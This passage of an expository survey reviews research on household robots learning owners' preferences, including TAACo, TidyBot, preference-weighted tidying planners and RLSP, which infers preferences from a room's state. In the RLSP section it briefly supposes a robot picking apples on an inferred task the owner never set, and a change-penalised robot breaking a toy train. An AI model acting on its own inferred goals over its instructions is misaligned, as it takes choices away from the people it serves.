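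Some of the disagreement may come from people answering inconsistently. People asked the same 80 questions a month later would probably change some answers, and the study reports no repeat interviews that would show how many. A kappa of 0.23 between two people is stronger evidence that their preferences differ if each would score 0.9 against their own earlier answers than if each would score 0.5.

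Patel and Chernova calculated that participants would have needed an average of 76.5 explicit rules for every 100 scenarios, so each rule would cover only about 1.3 scenarios. At that rate, ten rules would cover about 13 scenarios out of 100, and few of the rules a person had already written would apply to the next task. An owner could do better by starting with the rules that cover the most scenarios, but the exceptions would still make the list long.

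The paper does not explain how the researchers counted rules, and the total depends on what a rule is allowed to mention. "Do nothing dangerous" could replace many separate rules about stoves and drills, but the robot would then have to judge which tasks its owner considers dangerous. Polanyi saw the same difficulty in applying maxims. An owner can write many concrete rules, or a few abstract ones that the robot may not be able to apply.

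### From reasons to predictions

Patel and Chernova used a model called TAACo (Task Adaptation using Abstract Concepts) to try to make abstract rules usable. It predicts which of the four responses a person would want for a task she has never discussed.

TAACo starts from a description of the task in words, covering the action, the wider activity, the objects and the location. The large language model GPT-4 then scores how well each part fits a list of concepts, such as whether an object is fragile or an action is noisy. Each participant's list had 23 to 27 concepts, some taken from that person's own explanations. A small neural network, trained on only one person's answers, uses these scores and eight yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether guests are present, to choose a response.

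The network also trains on the reasons people gave. Suppose someone refuses help with cooking pasta because she is particular about food. The network learns to predict the refusal and is rewarded for basing that prediction on the concept "particular about food". If omelettes also score highly on this concept, the network will predict that she wants to cook those herself too. It can also give the concept as its explanation.

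With 40 answers from each person to learn from, the methods made these shares of correct predictions:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules drawn from the 40 answers | 46% |
| GPT-4, given the same answers and reasons | about 61% |
| TAACo without concepts | 58.5% |
| TAACo without training on people's reasons | 64.4% |
| TAACo | 70.9% |
| TAACo with concept scores corrected from people's own reasons | 89% |

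The rules did badly because they seldom applied to new tasks. They supplied the right answer for only 17% of tasks, and the default response, "do it now", happened to be right for another 29%. The corrections behind the 89% in the last row used reasons that people had given for the test tasks themselves, so that figure is not a realistic target, but it does suggest that many of TAACo's errors came from GPT-4's scores. Some were mistakes, such as treating a pot as something that involves an open flame. Others reflected differences between people. For example, not everyone who is particular about cooking is particular about mixing cake batter.

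TAACo mostly erred by leaving tasks undone, but in 9% of cases it would have done something the person wanted to prevent. That error rate is far too high for a ban on lighting the stove, which would be safer as a hard limit. One participant did not want the robot to touch their pet. TAACo did not learn this because its training examples included neither of the two pet-grooming tasks. A single written rule would have covered both.

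These results date from 2024, and current language models would probably make fewer of GPT-4's obvious mistakes. Later work has moved away from one long interview at the start. *PARAssist* (2026), which deals with ambiguous requests to robots, describes a method like TAACo's among earlier ways of personalising a robot's help. *ADAPT* (2025) trains a robot's planner to ask about a preference when it needs to know, and *Pack It My Way* (2026) compares a voice agent with a human expert as the go-between for a person teaching a robot to pack. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed people about how much control they want to keep, using four versions of a household robot, from one that starts tasks on its own to one that the owner steers remotely.

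### When people invent their reasons

TAACo learns from people's explanations of why they want something, and psychologists have good evidence that such explanations can be wrong. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the rightmost pair. When asked why, they did not mention its position.

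In later experiments, Johansson, Hall and other researchers asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had picked it. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials. In most of the others, they explained a choice they had never made. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) found much the same with another 80 people. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes a taste test in which people also missed more than half of the swaps between two jams.

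*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, however, presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people can detect a swap without reporting it. So some participants may have noticed the swap and gone along with the experimenter, much as the woman with arthritis went along with the guest's apparent indifference to being bumped.

Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether better questions would help. Thirty students each chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of each student's choices. For two of these, the students looked at the photograph immediately and explained why they had chosen it. For the third, the photograph stayed face down during an explicitation interview of 17 to 45 minutes. The students detected 33% of the swaps without the interview and 80% with it, including swaps they mentioned only later. They detected 10% immediately without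 the interview and 32% with it.

This is a large effect, but it mainly shows that people remembered the face. Someone who has spent half an hour picturing a woman with dark hair will probably notice if the photograph shows somebody else, whether or not they know why they preferred the first woman. The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the recordings show no hints about the faces, but the result would be more convincing if the interviewer had not known. *Neurophenomenology revisited* discusses a "double-blind interview" in which the interviewer has not seen the material either. *The lived experience of remembering a 'good' interview* makes a more modest claim for such interviews, that they re-enact an experience but do not fully recover it.

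The few students who still missed the swap after the interview had all relied on the general feeling a face gave them, whereas most of those who noticed it had compared features such as the eyes or hair. This pattern suggests, though the numbers are very small, that the interview helps least with the judgements people find hardest to put into words, such as tacit preferences. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* argues that guiding people's attention inwards might help them report more of their thinking, but acknowledges that researchers have hardly tested this with objective measurements.

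The best recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot quality. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed at 0.75 or above when these people were excluded.

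Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accurate guesses, were worse than the participant at working out the weights. Participants therefore seem to have known something about their own thinking that their choices did not reveal. They were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% identified their method correctly, though guessing would have given about 17%.

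Morris and colleagues' results suggest that the warehouse participants could have at least roughly ranked their rules, although Wilde and colleagues expected them to find it hard to assign weights. But the homes and films came in tables that already listed every attribute, and nobody has made such a list for a real living room. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of influences that are less explicit.

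TAACo provides some evidence that people's stated reasons are connected to their preferences rather than invented. Training on those reasons raised the share of correct predictions from 64.4% to 70.9%. However, all the answers came from the same interviews, and someone who has just said that she is particular about cooking may turn down the next cooking task to stay consistent. Testing whether her reason holds outside the interview would require observing what she does when a robot offers to mix the batter.

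Much of what people say in interviews is useful to a robot even if they are wrong about what drives their choices. Patel and Chernova's participants mentioned a tight closet, free weekends and people asleep in the house, which are all facts that anyone can check. A robot that only watched behaviour could miss such facts or be misled. If it saw somebody water the plants every day, it might conclude that they wanted to keep the job, when they were too busy for it during the week.

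In another example, from the robotic furniture study, Lee and colleagues interviewed a participant who left empty snack items in view to check whether they had taken their medicine. On camera, these would look like litter, and a tidying robot would throw them away.

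## Turning examples of tidying into rules

Patel and Chernova's interviews established which tasks people would hand over to a robot. A robot that tidies also has to know where everything goes, and few people would sit through an interview about every object they own. It is easier for an owner to put a few things away and let the robot infer where the rest go.

How much the robot has to learn depends on how much people differ. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange the same objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. Participants dragged each object to one of the available places, such as a drawer, the fridge or the coffee table. They did this twice in each room, once starting from scratch and once rearranging an existing layout.

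To compare two people, the researchers listed each arrangement as pairs of an object and its place. They then divided the number of pairs on both lists by the number on at least one of them, which gives the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two people each put away ten objects and agree on four, they share four pairs and each have six of their own. That makes 16 different pairs, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The average in the study was 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, which means two people put roughly four objects out of ten in the same place. The index is lower than the share of objects they agree on because each disagreement counts as two pairs in the denominator. Kitchens scored 0.33 (about five objects in ten) and living rooms 0.22 (between three and four), perhaps because most people keep cutlery in a drawer, while a magazine could go on any of several tables.

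Some of this disagreement is probably indifference. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in the same piece of furniture, such as a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. For a fridge, it compared five of these people with two artificial users who followed fixed rules like "Put produce on the middle shelf". The real people varied more from one another, and each was also less consistent from one arrangement to the next. Somebody who puts the peanut butter on a different shelf each time may not mind which of those shelves a robot picks.

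### From four garments to a rule

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built TidyBot, a wheeled robot that uses an arm to pick objects off the floor and put them away. It learns where objects go from a handful of example placements that the user types in. A large language model summarises these examples as a general rule.

In the researchers' example, the user specifies that a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The program writes these placements as code, with one command per garment. Below them it starts a comment with the word "Summary", which the language model completes with "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."

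A second prompt contains this sentence, the two places and four new garments, but not the original examples. The model completes a command for each garment, assigning the black socks and the navy socks to the closet, and the white shirt and the beige shirt to the drawer. Wu and colleagues chose a code format because language models are trained on a great deal of code and a program can easily read the answer.

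Without the summary, the model had to place the new garments directly from the same examples. It put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, the reverse of the colour rule in each case. It was apparently separating socks from shirts, which is a common way to store clothes, but this user had put a yellow shirt in the drawer with the socks.

The summary also makes it easier for the robot to recognise objects. The program extracts the categories from the rule, so an image classifier called CLIP only has to distinguish light-coloured from dark-coloured clothing. CLIP classified 95.5% of the robot's close-up pictures correctly when choosing among the two to five categories of a typical summary, 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the room, and 52.3% when choosing among the names of every object in the experiments.

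### Testing the summaries

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, divided equally among living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five places to put things. For each place, the program received two example objects and then had to sort two new ones. The table gives the share of new objects that each method put in the right place.

| Method | New objects placed correctly |
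|---|---|
| Language model with no examples, using common sense | 45.6% |
| Nearest example in a hand-built dictionary of word meanings | 67.5% |
| Nearest example according to RoBERTa, a model of text | 77.8% |
| Language model with examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Nearest example according to CLIP | 83.7% |
| Language model with its own summary | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

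The three "nearest example" methods put each new object with the most similar example, so they struggle when the user's rule doesn't follow ordinary similarity. Dress trousers are close to sweatpants in meaning, but somebody who separates formal from casual clothes wants them apart. Summarising failed mostly when the language model listed the example objects instead of finding a category for them. It also sometimes merged two places, such as by turning a top and a bottom drawer into "drawers". These results are for a 2022 version of GPT-3. Older or different models did worse, with two of them at 75.7%, so a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

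The most relevant result for tacit preferences is in the last row of the table, where the language model placed 97.5% of the new objects correctly using a rule that a person had written in about a sentence. People could therefore put into words nearly all the preferences in the benchmark, such as sorting by category, material or function. The method saves owners from having to think up a rule, which is valuable for preferences they haven't stated. But the benchmark can hardly show whether the method works for preferences that people cannot state, because it contains almost none.

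The user study has a similar limit, because its participants were working out an imaginary user's preferences from the same examples as the program and did not have to live with the results. Forty people from the researchers' own institutions judged which of two sets of new placements better matched the example placements. They preferred TidyBot's in 46.9% of cases and the CLIP method's in 19.1%. They rated the two equal in the rest, which included scenarios where both methods had given identical answers.

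Wu and colleagues tested the real robot in eight scenarios, three times each, with ten objects on the floor each time. The robot put 85.0% of the 240 objects in the right place. Its overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, CLIP classified 95.5% of those correctly, and the arm succeeded with 96.2%. These three rates multiply to 85%, so errors in locating, classifying and handling objects account for all the failures. The language model chose the right place and the right way of handling the object every time, given its category. In these tests, working out the owner's preferences was easier than recognising and moving the objects, although the researchers had chosen preferences that were easy to summarise.

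### Several rules for the same examples

The colour rule is not the only one that fits the four garments. The user might keep dark shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer. Or the purple and black shirts might be the ones she wears to work, which she hangs up so that they don't crease. Each of these rules explains all four examples. Suppose that, among the new garments, only the white shirt is for work:

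| New garment | Dark clothes in the closet | Dark shirts in the closet | Work shirts in the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer | Drawer |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Drawer | Closet |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |

The three rules give the same answer only for the beige shirt. More examples of pale T-shirts in the drawer would not help, because they fit all three rules. A single pair of black socks in the drawer would eliminate the first rule. People who pick examples casually have no reason to pick the informative ones, because they don't know which rules the robot is considering.

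The third rule is the hardest for TidyBot to find, because it cannot infer from the words "black shirt" that the owner wears the shirt to work. One of the sample summaries that Wu and colleagues put in the prompt has the same problem. In that example, yoga pants and sports shorts go in the hamper, a wool sweater and black jeans go on the bed, and the summary is to put athletic clothes in the hamper. But the owner may have put her sports clothes there because they were dirty from the gym, in which case a robot that followed the summary would put her clean ones in the wash too.

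*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this kind of ambiguity leads to the wrong rule. Given two demonstrations of how somebody stocks a fridge, a language model that simply summarised them recovered the intended preference in 35% of 100 test cases. Keeping several candidate rules and asking roughly two yes-or-no questions raised this to 58%, though another language model played the user.

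An owner could also catch a wrong rule by reading it. "Put athletic clothes in the hamper" is short, and she would probably object to it straight away. She would have more trouble spotting a problem in a rule that sounds right but fails for objects she isn't thinking about, as the warehouse participants did with rules they had written themselves.

### Real shelves and fixed answers

Ramachandruni and Chernova used their collection of real arrangements to test several tidying programs. They hid one of a person's six arrangements, removed some or all of its objects and had each program put them back. A version of TidyBot chose the same shelf or surface as the person for 44% of the objects, and the researchers' own program, ContextSortLM, did so for 59%.

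This 44% isn't directly comparable with the 91.2% above, and it doesn't show that TidyBot fails with real people. The TidyBot version saw only one of the person's five other arrangements, picked at random, and it ignored what was already on the shelves. The scoring was also strict. When a cabinet has several identical shelves, people may care which things go together but not which shelf they go on, yet a program got no credit if it chose a different shelf from the person. When 108 other people ranked the programs' arrangements by how well they suited the person, few of the differences were statistically significant. The raters tolerated most variations, but objected when something irrelevant took up an easily reached shelf or a special place like the vegetable drawer.

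A fairer comparison is with a version of Wang and colleagues' program that asks no questions. It had the same information as ContextSortLM and ran on the same language model, but it condensed a person's arrangements into a single prose description, and it scored 53%. ContextSortLM instead keeps a structured list in which a group of objects can have more than one acceptable place, then chooses among those places by looking at what is already there. For example, it can put the peanut butter on the bottom shelf if the bread is there today. ContextSortLM scored six points higher, which suggests that a prose summary loses some of what the examples contained, because it tends to keep the usual place for an object and omit the occasional ones.

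The system in *RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can work without examples from the user. A model that takes in both images and text infers where new objects belong from what the containers in a room already hold. The researchers built 500 realistic simulated home scenes to test it. With no examples, it chose an acceptable container for 92.7% of objects, compared with 90.7% for TidyBot. With a few examples, it scored 94.6% and TidyBot scored 85.7%, although TidyBot did better in living rooms.

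These high scores are weak evidence that a program can learn personal preferences. The researchers decided in advance which containers were acceptable for each object, using criteria such as material, function, safety and hygiene, and applied the same answers to every user. In TidyBot's benchmark, by contrast, a language model without examples got fewer than half the objects right, because common sense is not enough to predict whether a particular person sorts shirts by colour. A program that scores 92.7% without any information about the user must be answering a question on which users hardly differ. TidyBot's score on the test with fixed answers fell when it received examples, which also suggests that the test depends little on personal preference.

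Knowing the right container was also not enough for the real robot in Sun and colleagues' study. When sorting 12 objects into three containers on a workbench, it put between four and seven in an acceptable place, depending on how the researchers had trained its movements.

### Asking people what they consider

Fashae and colleagues instead began with four general considerations from research on psychology, ergonomics and robotics, and used a questionnaire to find out how much each one matters to a person. The considerations are whether an object fits the space, suits the person's habits, is near things with a related use, and is where other people would expect to find it.

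After every arrangement, participants rated 12 statements, three for each consideration, from 1 to 5, without learning what the considerations were. They also rated their satisfaction with the arrangement from 0 to 100.

| Consideration | One of its three statements | Odds of higher satisfaction multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial fit | "I avoided placements that felt awkward or out of place." | 3.01 |
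| Habit | "I placed each item based on my everyday routine." | 1.90 |
| Related use | "I placed items together if they served a similar purpose." | 3.10 |
| Common expectation | "I placed items where most people would expect to find them." | 1.62 |

To check that the statements measured four different things, the researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people answer alike. For example, if people who say they followed their routine also tend to say they kept frequently used items within reach, the analysis attributes both answers to one underlying factor. The four factors it found explained 61% of the variation in the answers. Most statements grouped with the factor the researchers had intended, but one about habit grouped with spatial fit, and one about common expectation was split between spatial fit and its own factor. The factors also overlapped, with correlations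 from 0.30 to 0.48. People may not separate convenience from whether a spot is sensible, since a mug beside the kettle is both convenient and in a sensible spot.

Factor analysis can only sort statements that somebody has written. Three similarly worded statements about grouping objects tend to form a factor even if grouping is not one of the main things people think about, and beauty cannot appear as a factor if no statement mentions it.

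The last column of the table gives the multiplier for the odds of being highly satisfied when a person's rating of the consideration rises by one standard deviation. With a multiplier of three, for example, a one-in-three chance of being highly satisfied (odds of 1 to 2) becomes a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2). The figure for common expectation could be due to chance, while the other three were statistically significant.

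The result for spatial fit is less informative than it looks. It was measured with three statements: that the participant had a clear spot in mind for each item, put items as close as possible to their ideal spot and avoided placements that felt awkward. None of them is about the layout of the room. A participant who put everything where she wanted it would agree with all three and also be satisfied, whatever her reasons. "Felt awkward" could even cover a tacit preference, since she could notice that something was wrong without identifying what it was. Most of the variation in satisfaction came from some participants being generally more satisfied than others. The ratings and the type of task explained only 10% to 20% of it.

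### Adding up the scores

Fashae and colleagues then turned the answers into a reward function for a planner. The function is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1 for each arrangement. To get the weights, they averaged each person's ratings for each consideration and scaled the four averages to add up to 1. The score for spatial fit averages 1/(1 + d) over the objects, where d is an object's distance from its usual position, so an object in its usual position scores 1 and one a unit away scores 0.5. For habit, the planner subtracts from 1 the squared difference between how often people use an object and how easy its place is to reach. A rarely used bottle of cleaner therefore loses points in a place that is easy to reach, as does an often-used kettle at the back of a cupboard. The third score rewards keeping related objects close together and unrelated ones apart. For the fourth,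 GPT-4 judges how normal each placement is.

The planner puts the objects away one at a time. Before each step it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many ways of finishing the job and focuses on those that have scored well so far.

One participant's answers gave weights of 0.34 for spatial fit, 0.40 for habit, 0.18 for related use and 0.08 for common expectation. The planner put her box of crackers in the fridge, whereas she had left it on the kitchen island. Invented scores show how this can happen:

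| Place for the crackers | Spatial fit | Habit | Related use | Common expectation | Total with her weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.625 |
| Kitchen island | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.698 | 0.725 |

With her weights, small advantages on the first three scores outweigh the fact that hardly anybody keeps crackers in a fridge. But she probably said that other people's expectations had mattered little because she never considered the fridge, and surely not because she would accept odd places for the sake of convenience. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common expectations rule out some places before people weigh up the rest. A planner could do the same, excluding the strangest placements first and applying the weights only to what remains. The weighted prohibitions in the warehouse raised the same issue.

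The researchers tested the planner on four participants, whom they had selected because their weights differed, with ten objects each.

| Main consideration | Room | Objects in the same place as the participant's |
|---|---|---|
| Related use | Kitchen | 9 of 10 |
| Habit | Kitchen | 8 of 10 |
| Spatial fit | Living room | 6 of 10 |
| None (four equal weights) | Living room | 4 of 10 |

Accuracy ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, but the table cannot show whether the weights made any difference. The two best results come from the kitchen, where people agree more anyway. The planner also learned the usual positions and related objects from participants' earlier arrangements, so it would do fairly well on popular placements with anybody's weights. If 70% of people keep the kettle on the counter and the rest keep it in a cupboard, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, but a planner that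 always chooses the counter is right 70% of the time. To test whether the weights mattered, Fashae and colleagues would have needed to run the planner again with another participant's weights, or compare it with always choosing the most popular place for each object.

Four numbers also cannot represent a particular habit. The participant with the crackers kept her potatoes in the fridge, but the planner put them on a metal rack. It could not have learned where she keeps them from how much she cares about routine in general, but it could have from a single example. Examples, however, show where things go but not which consideration should take priority when two conflict. A planner could use both methods, with the questionnaire helping it choose among rules that fit the same examples. For instance, somebody who cares a great deal about related use probably wants her black socks with her other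 socks.

### What a list of containers leaves out

Participants in the same study could add free-text comments, and between 21% and 32% of these raised something that the researchers had not built into the four considerations. Some of these points, such as a cupboard that a short person cannot reach, fitted in fairly well, but how the room looks and what other people in the home want did not.

One participant had put many objects on the coffee table because they didn't belong in a living room. The task had no option to leave an object unplaced, and TidyBot also assumes that every object has a place. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) adds that option. Its system, APOLLO, trains a small model on one user's earlier arrangements and queries a large language model when the small model's two best guesses are nearly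 tied.

Working alone, the language model placed 30% of objects correctly, compared with 17% for the small model, but it recognised only 22% of the objects the user wanted left out, compared with 56%. APOLLO scored 25% and 47% on these measures, which gave it the best result over all the objects, just ahead of the small model alone. On Ramachandruni and Chernova's real arrangements, where every object had a place, APOLLO scored 61%, two percentage points more than ContextSortLM.

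A language model simulated the users who wanted things left out. It played ten types of person, such as one who likes everything on display and one who can reach only the lower shelves, and the researchers then randomly discarded 60% of its decisions to leave an object out of the arrangement. The test shows that programs built to place every object do badly when some should be left out, but it does not measure how often real people want that. APOLLO also would not stop a robot from tidying away a novel left face down on the arm of the sofa. It leaves an object out because the object does not belong in the arrangement, whereas the novel is already where its owner wants it, and a robot would have to work that out from the state of the room.

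Particular objects can matter for reasons that no category captures. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists who owns an object, what it means to them emotionally and what they personally use it for. One of two similar mugs may have belonged to somebody's grandmother, for example. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) avoids the problem in its tidying task by giving the robot a household memory that already states where belongings go. A real owner would have to supply some of that information. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026), which is about finding lost objects rather than tidying, distinguishes objects that nearly everyone keeps in the same place from those whose location depends on the resident. A robot that personalises its guesses about the first kind risks learning from chance placements. The gap between kitchens and living rooms in Fashae and colleagues' study suggests that tidying robots could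 make a similar distinction, and save their questions and examples for the living room.

Most homes have more than one occupant, but every method in this section learns from one person at a time. If two flatmates each give TidyBot half of the examples, it will look for a single rule behind both sets and may find one that neither person holds. Averaging their questionnaire weights could produce a compromise that suits neither of them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a system that treats each person's preference as an argument, weighs the arguments in light of the situation and selects one preference to act on. This avoids blending preferences, but somebody still has to decide what makes one flatmate's argument stronger. Collin and Ayub leave shared homes to future work.

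A picture may be more useful than a rule for learning how a user wants a tidied space to look. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) tested a system on six people that shows the user an image of the tidied desk for approval, so the user can object to how it looks without explaining why. Most tidying programs cannot represent such an objection, because their output is a list of objects and containers. Fashae and colleagues' planner put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both of its living-room participants, who had put it on the sofa. If the planner had chosen the sofa, the pillow would have counted as correct whether it leaned against the arm to support somebody reading or stood upright in a row.

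## Reading preferences from the state of a room

Most tidying programs learn from something the owner provides, such as example placements or answers to a questionnaire. But someone who has lived in a home for years has already arranged it, so a robot could learn some of her preferences by looking around. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

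In the main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase standing in the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

Alice's wish is an unstated preference. People easily forget such wishes because their homes already satisfy them. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe chores as changes people want in their house, and point out that most possible changes are bad. A full list of the changes somebody doesn't want, which researchers call side effects, would be far longer than an instruction naming the change she does want.

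### Simulating the past

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It weighs features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and uses the same maximum causal entropy model of behaviour that researchers apply to recorded driving. With a recording of Alice, a program could calculate how probable her actions were under any set of weights. RLSP has only the room as she left it, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended there:

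p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ)

p(τ | θ) = p(s_start) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t, θ) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

s₀ is the present state, θ contains the weights, and τ is a history of T steps ending in s₀. The second line gives the probability of one history. It multiplies the probability of the starting state by two factors for each step: the probability π that a person with these weights would take that action, and the probability P that the action would have that result. RLSP looks for the weights that make the present state most probable.

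Suppose a vase stands in the middle of a room, and Alice has crossed the room three times, each time walking either round the middle or straight through it. The vase is intact only if she walked round every time. An owner who is indifferent to vases walks round half the time, so the probability of an intact vase is 0.5³, or 0.125. A careful owner walks round 95% of the time, which gives 0.95³, or 0.857. If the robot initially considered both kinds of owner equally likely, then after it sees the intact vase, the probability that Alice is careful is 0.857/(0.857 + 0.125), or about 87%.

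If the vase is replaced with a carpet that doesn't show footprints, all eight histories end in the same room. Their probabilities add up to 1 whether Alice likes walking on carpets or avoids them, so the robot still gives each possibility a 50% chance. The pristine carpet in Jeon and colleagues' example, however, would show footprints. Only one of the eight histories leaves it unmarked, so the robot can learn as much from it as from the vase.

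RLSP chooses among all possible weights, not just two types of owner, so it improves a guess step by step. It finds the histories that are likely given the current guess and the present state, then treats them as if they were recordings of Alice. The correction, similar to the one for recorded driving, is the features of each imagined history minus the features that a person with the guessed weights would produce, with more probable histories counting for more. If the guess is that Alice doesn't mind breaking vases, the modelled Alice breaks some of them. The imagined histories contain no broken vases, so the weight on broken vases falls. The algorithm also starts with a mild assumption that weights are close to zero. Without it, the penalty for breaking a vase could grow without limit, because a more careful Alice always makes an intact vase more probable.

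### Comparing RLSP with a penalty for change

A robot could also protect the vase by avoiding changes in general. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two penalties for change in small simulated rooms divided into squares. One penalises any difference from the features the robot saw at the start. The other, Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, penalises the robot for closing off possibilities that would have stayed open if it had done nothing. For instance, breaking a vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole.

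In each room, the robot received a reward that stood for Alice's instruction and was usually incomplete. RLSP combined this with what it had inferred:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_instruction

The number λ determines how much the instruction counts, and the researchers tuned the corresponding number for every method.

| Room | Instruction alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
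|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete instruction | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

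The toy train runs round a track, so its position keeps changing. A robot penalised simply for change immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because no preference about it would help to explain the state of the room.

In the battery room, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery in time. One of the two spare batteries is gone, and the train is running. RLSP inferred that Alice wants to keep it running, so the robot delivered the last battery even when its instruction mentioned only the purple door. Both penalties treated using up the battery as damage. RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice dislikes having batteries around, because the room would look nearly the same if she had wanted to get rid of them. That error did no harm here, but in a real home it could lead a robot to throw away the spares.

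The robot in the apple room had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket that had once been empty and started picking more. Shah and colleagues doubt this is always desirable, since a robot might pursue a task it inferred instead of the one Alice set. She may also want to pick the apples herself, just as one of Patel and Chernova's participants wanted to keep watering the plants at weekends.

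The researchers designed these rooms to show what the method could and could not do, so we cannot infer from the table how often it would work elsewhere. The table does show that a penalty for change applies to changes somebody wants as well as to damage.

Combining an inferred reward with an instruction is also harder than the formula makes it look. RLSP infers the reward that best explains the room's current state, and that reward usually favours leaving the room alone, while a chore requires changing it. If an owner asks a robot to clear the floor, the robot might dismantle the child's half-built railway if the instruction has too much weight, or leave the dirty socks if it has too little. The researchers could tune λ because they had written the true reward themselves, but nobody can write down a real owner's true reward.

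### Why the distant vase breaks

In the last room, the vase stands far from Alice's shortest path but directly on the robot's. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot's estimate of the chance that she cares is therefore 50%, as it was with the carpet. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase.

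When Shah and colleagues repeated the test without telling the robot where Alice had started, the robot did better. It now had to consider that she might have started at the purple door, from which the shortest path led through the vase. In the earlier calculation, suppose it is equally likely that all three of her trips passed the vase or that none did. The probability of an intact vase is then 0.56 for the indifferent owner and 0.93 for the careful one, so the robot's confidence that she is careful rises to 62%. In the experiment, this kind of uncertainty was enough to make the robot avoid the vase.

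This success was partly luck. Alice had not passed the vase, and a robot that later found out where she had started would lose its reason to be careful. This problem arises because RLSP settles on one set of weights. A weight near zero could mean that Alice doesn't care about vases or that the robot has no evidence either way, and the robot behaves the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that keeps a range of plausible weights, which would let a robot recognise its uncertainty and ask Alice. They found it slower and noisier in early experiments and did not test it further. A robot could also fall back on a penalty for irreversible changes wherever the room gives it no evidence.

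RLSP also requires an assumption about how long Alice has been acting in the room. If the vase has survived ten trips instead of three, the robot's confidence rises from 87% to 99.8%, so a vase that has stood in a hallway for ten years is much better evidence than one that arrived yesterday. In experiments where RLSP assumed too short a time, its estimate of what Alice wanted stayed uncertain. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at learning tasks, because someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps, for example, does not seem to want apples very much.

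### Other reasons why a room looks as it does

In the experiments, RLSP had an exact model of what every action would do, and the researchers chose the features by hand. A home robot would have neither such a model nor hand-chosen features. Without a model of what people can change, it could not identify which parts of a room reflect a choice. RLSP would also fail to infer that people want things they did not arrange. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, but consider this a minor problem for household robots.

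Lack of space or money is a more serious problem in a home. Suppose a robot sees pans standing on the stove. An owner who likes them there leaves them out 90% of the time, while one who would rather put them away leaves them out 10% of the time. If the two kinds of owner were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this owner likes the pans there is now 90%. But if the cupboards are full, the second kind of owner also leaves them out 90% of the time, and the pans are no evidence of which kind she is. The robot therefore needs to take into account what else the owner could have done. It might see that the cupboards are full, but it can't see that she would have bought a larger kitchen if she could afford one.

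Habit creates a similar difficulty. The vase calculation assumed that an indifferent owner walks through the middle of the room half the time. If people usually reach the door along the wall, she might walk round the vase nine times out of ten out of habit. An intact vase after three trips then raises the robot's confidence only from 50% to 54%. How much the robot learns therefore depends on its guess about what an indifferent owner would have done, and it cannot check that guess by looking at the room.

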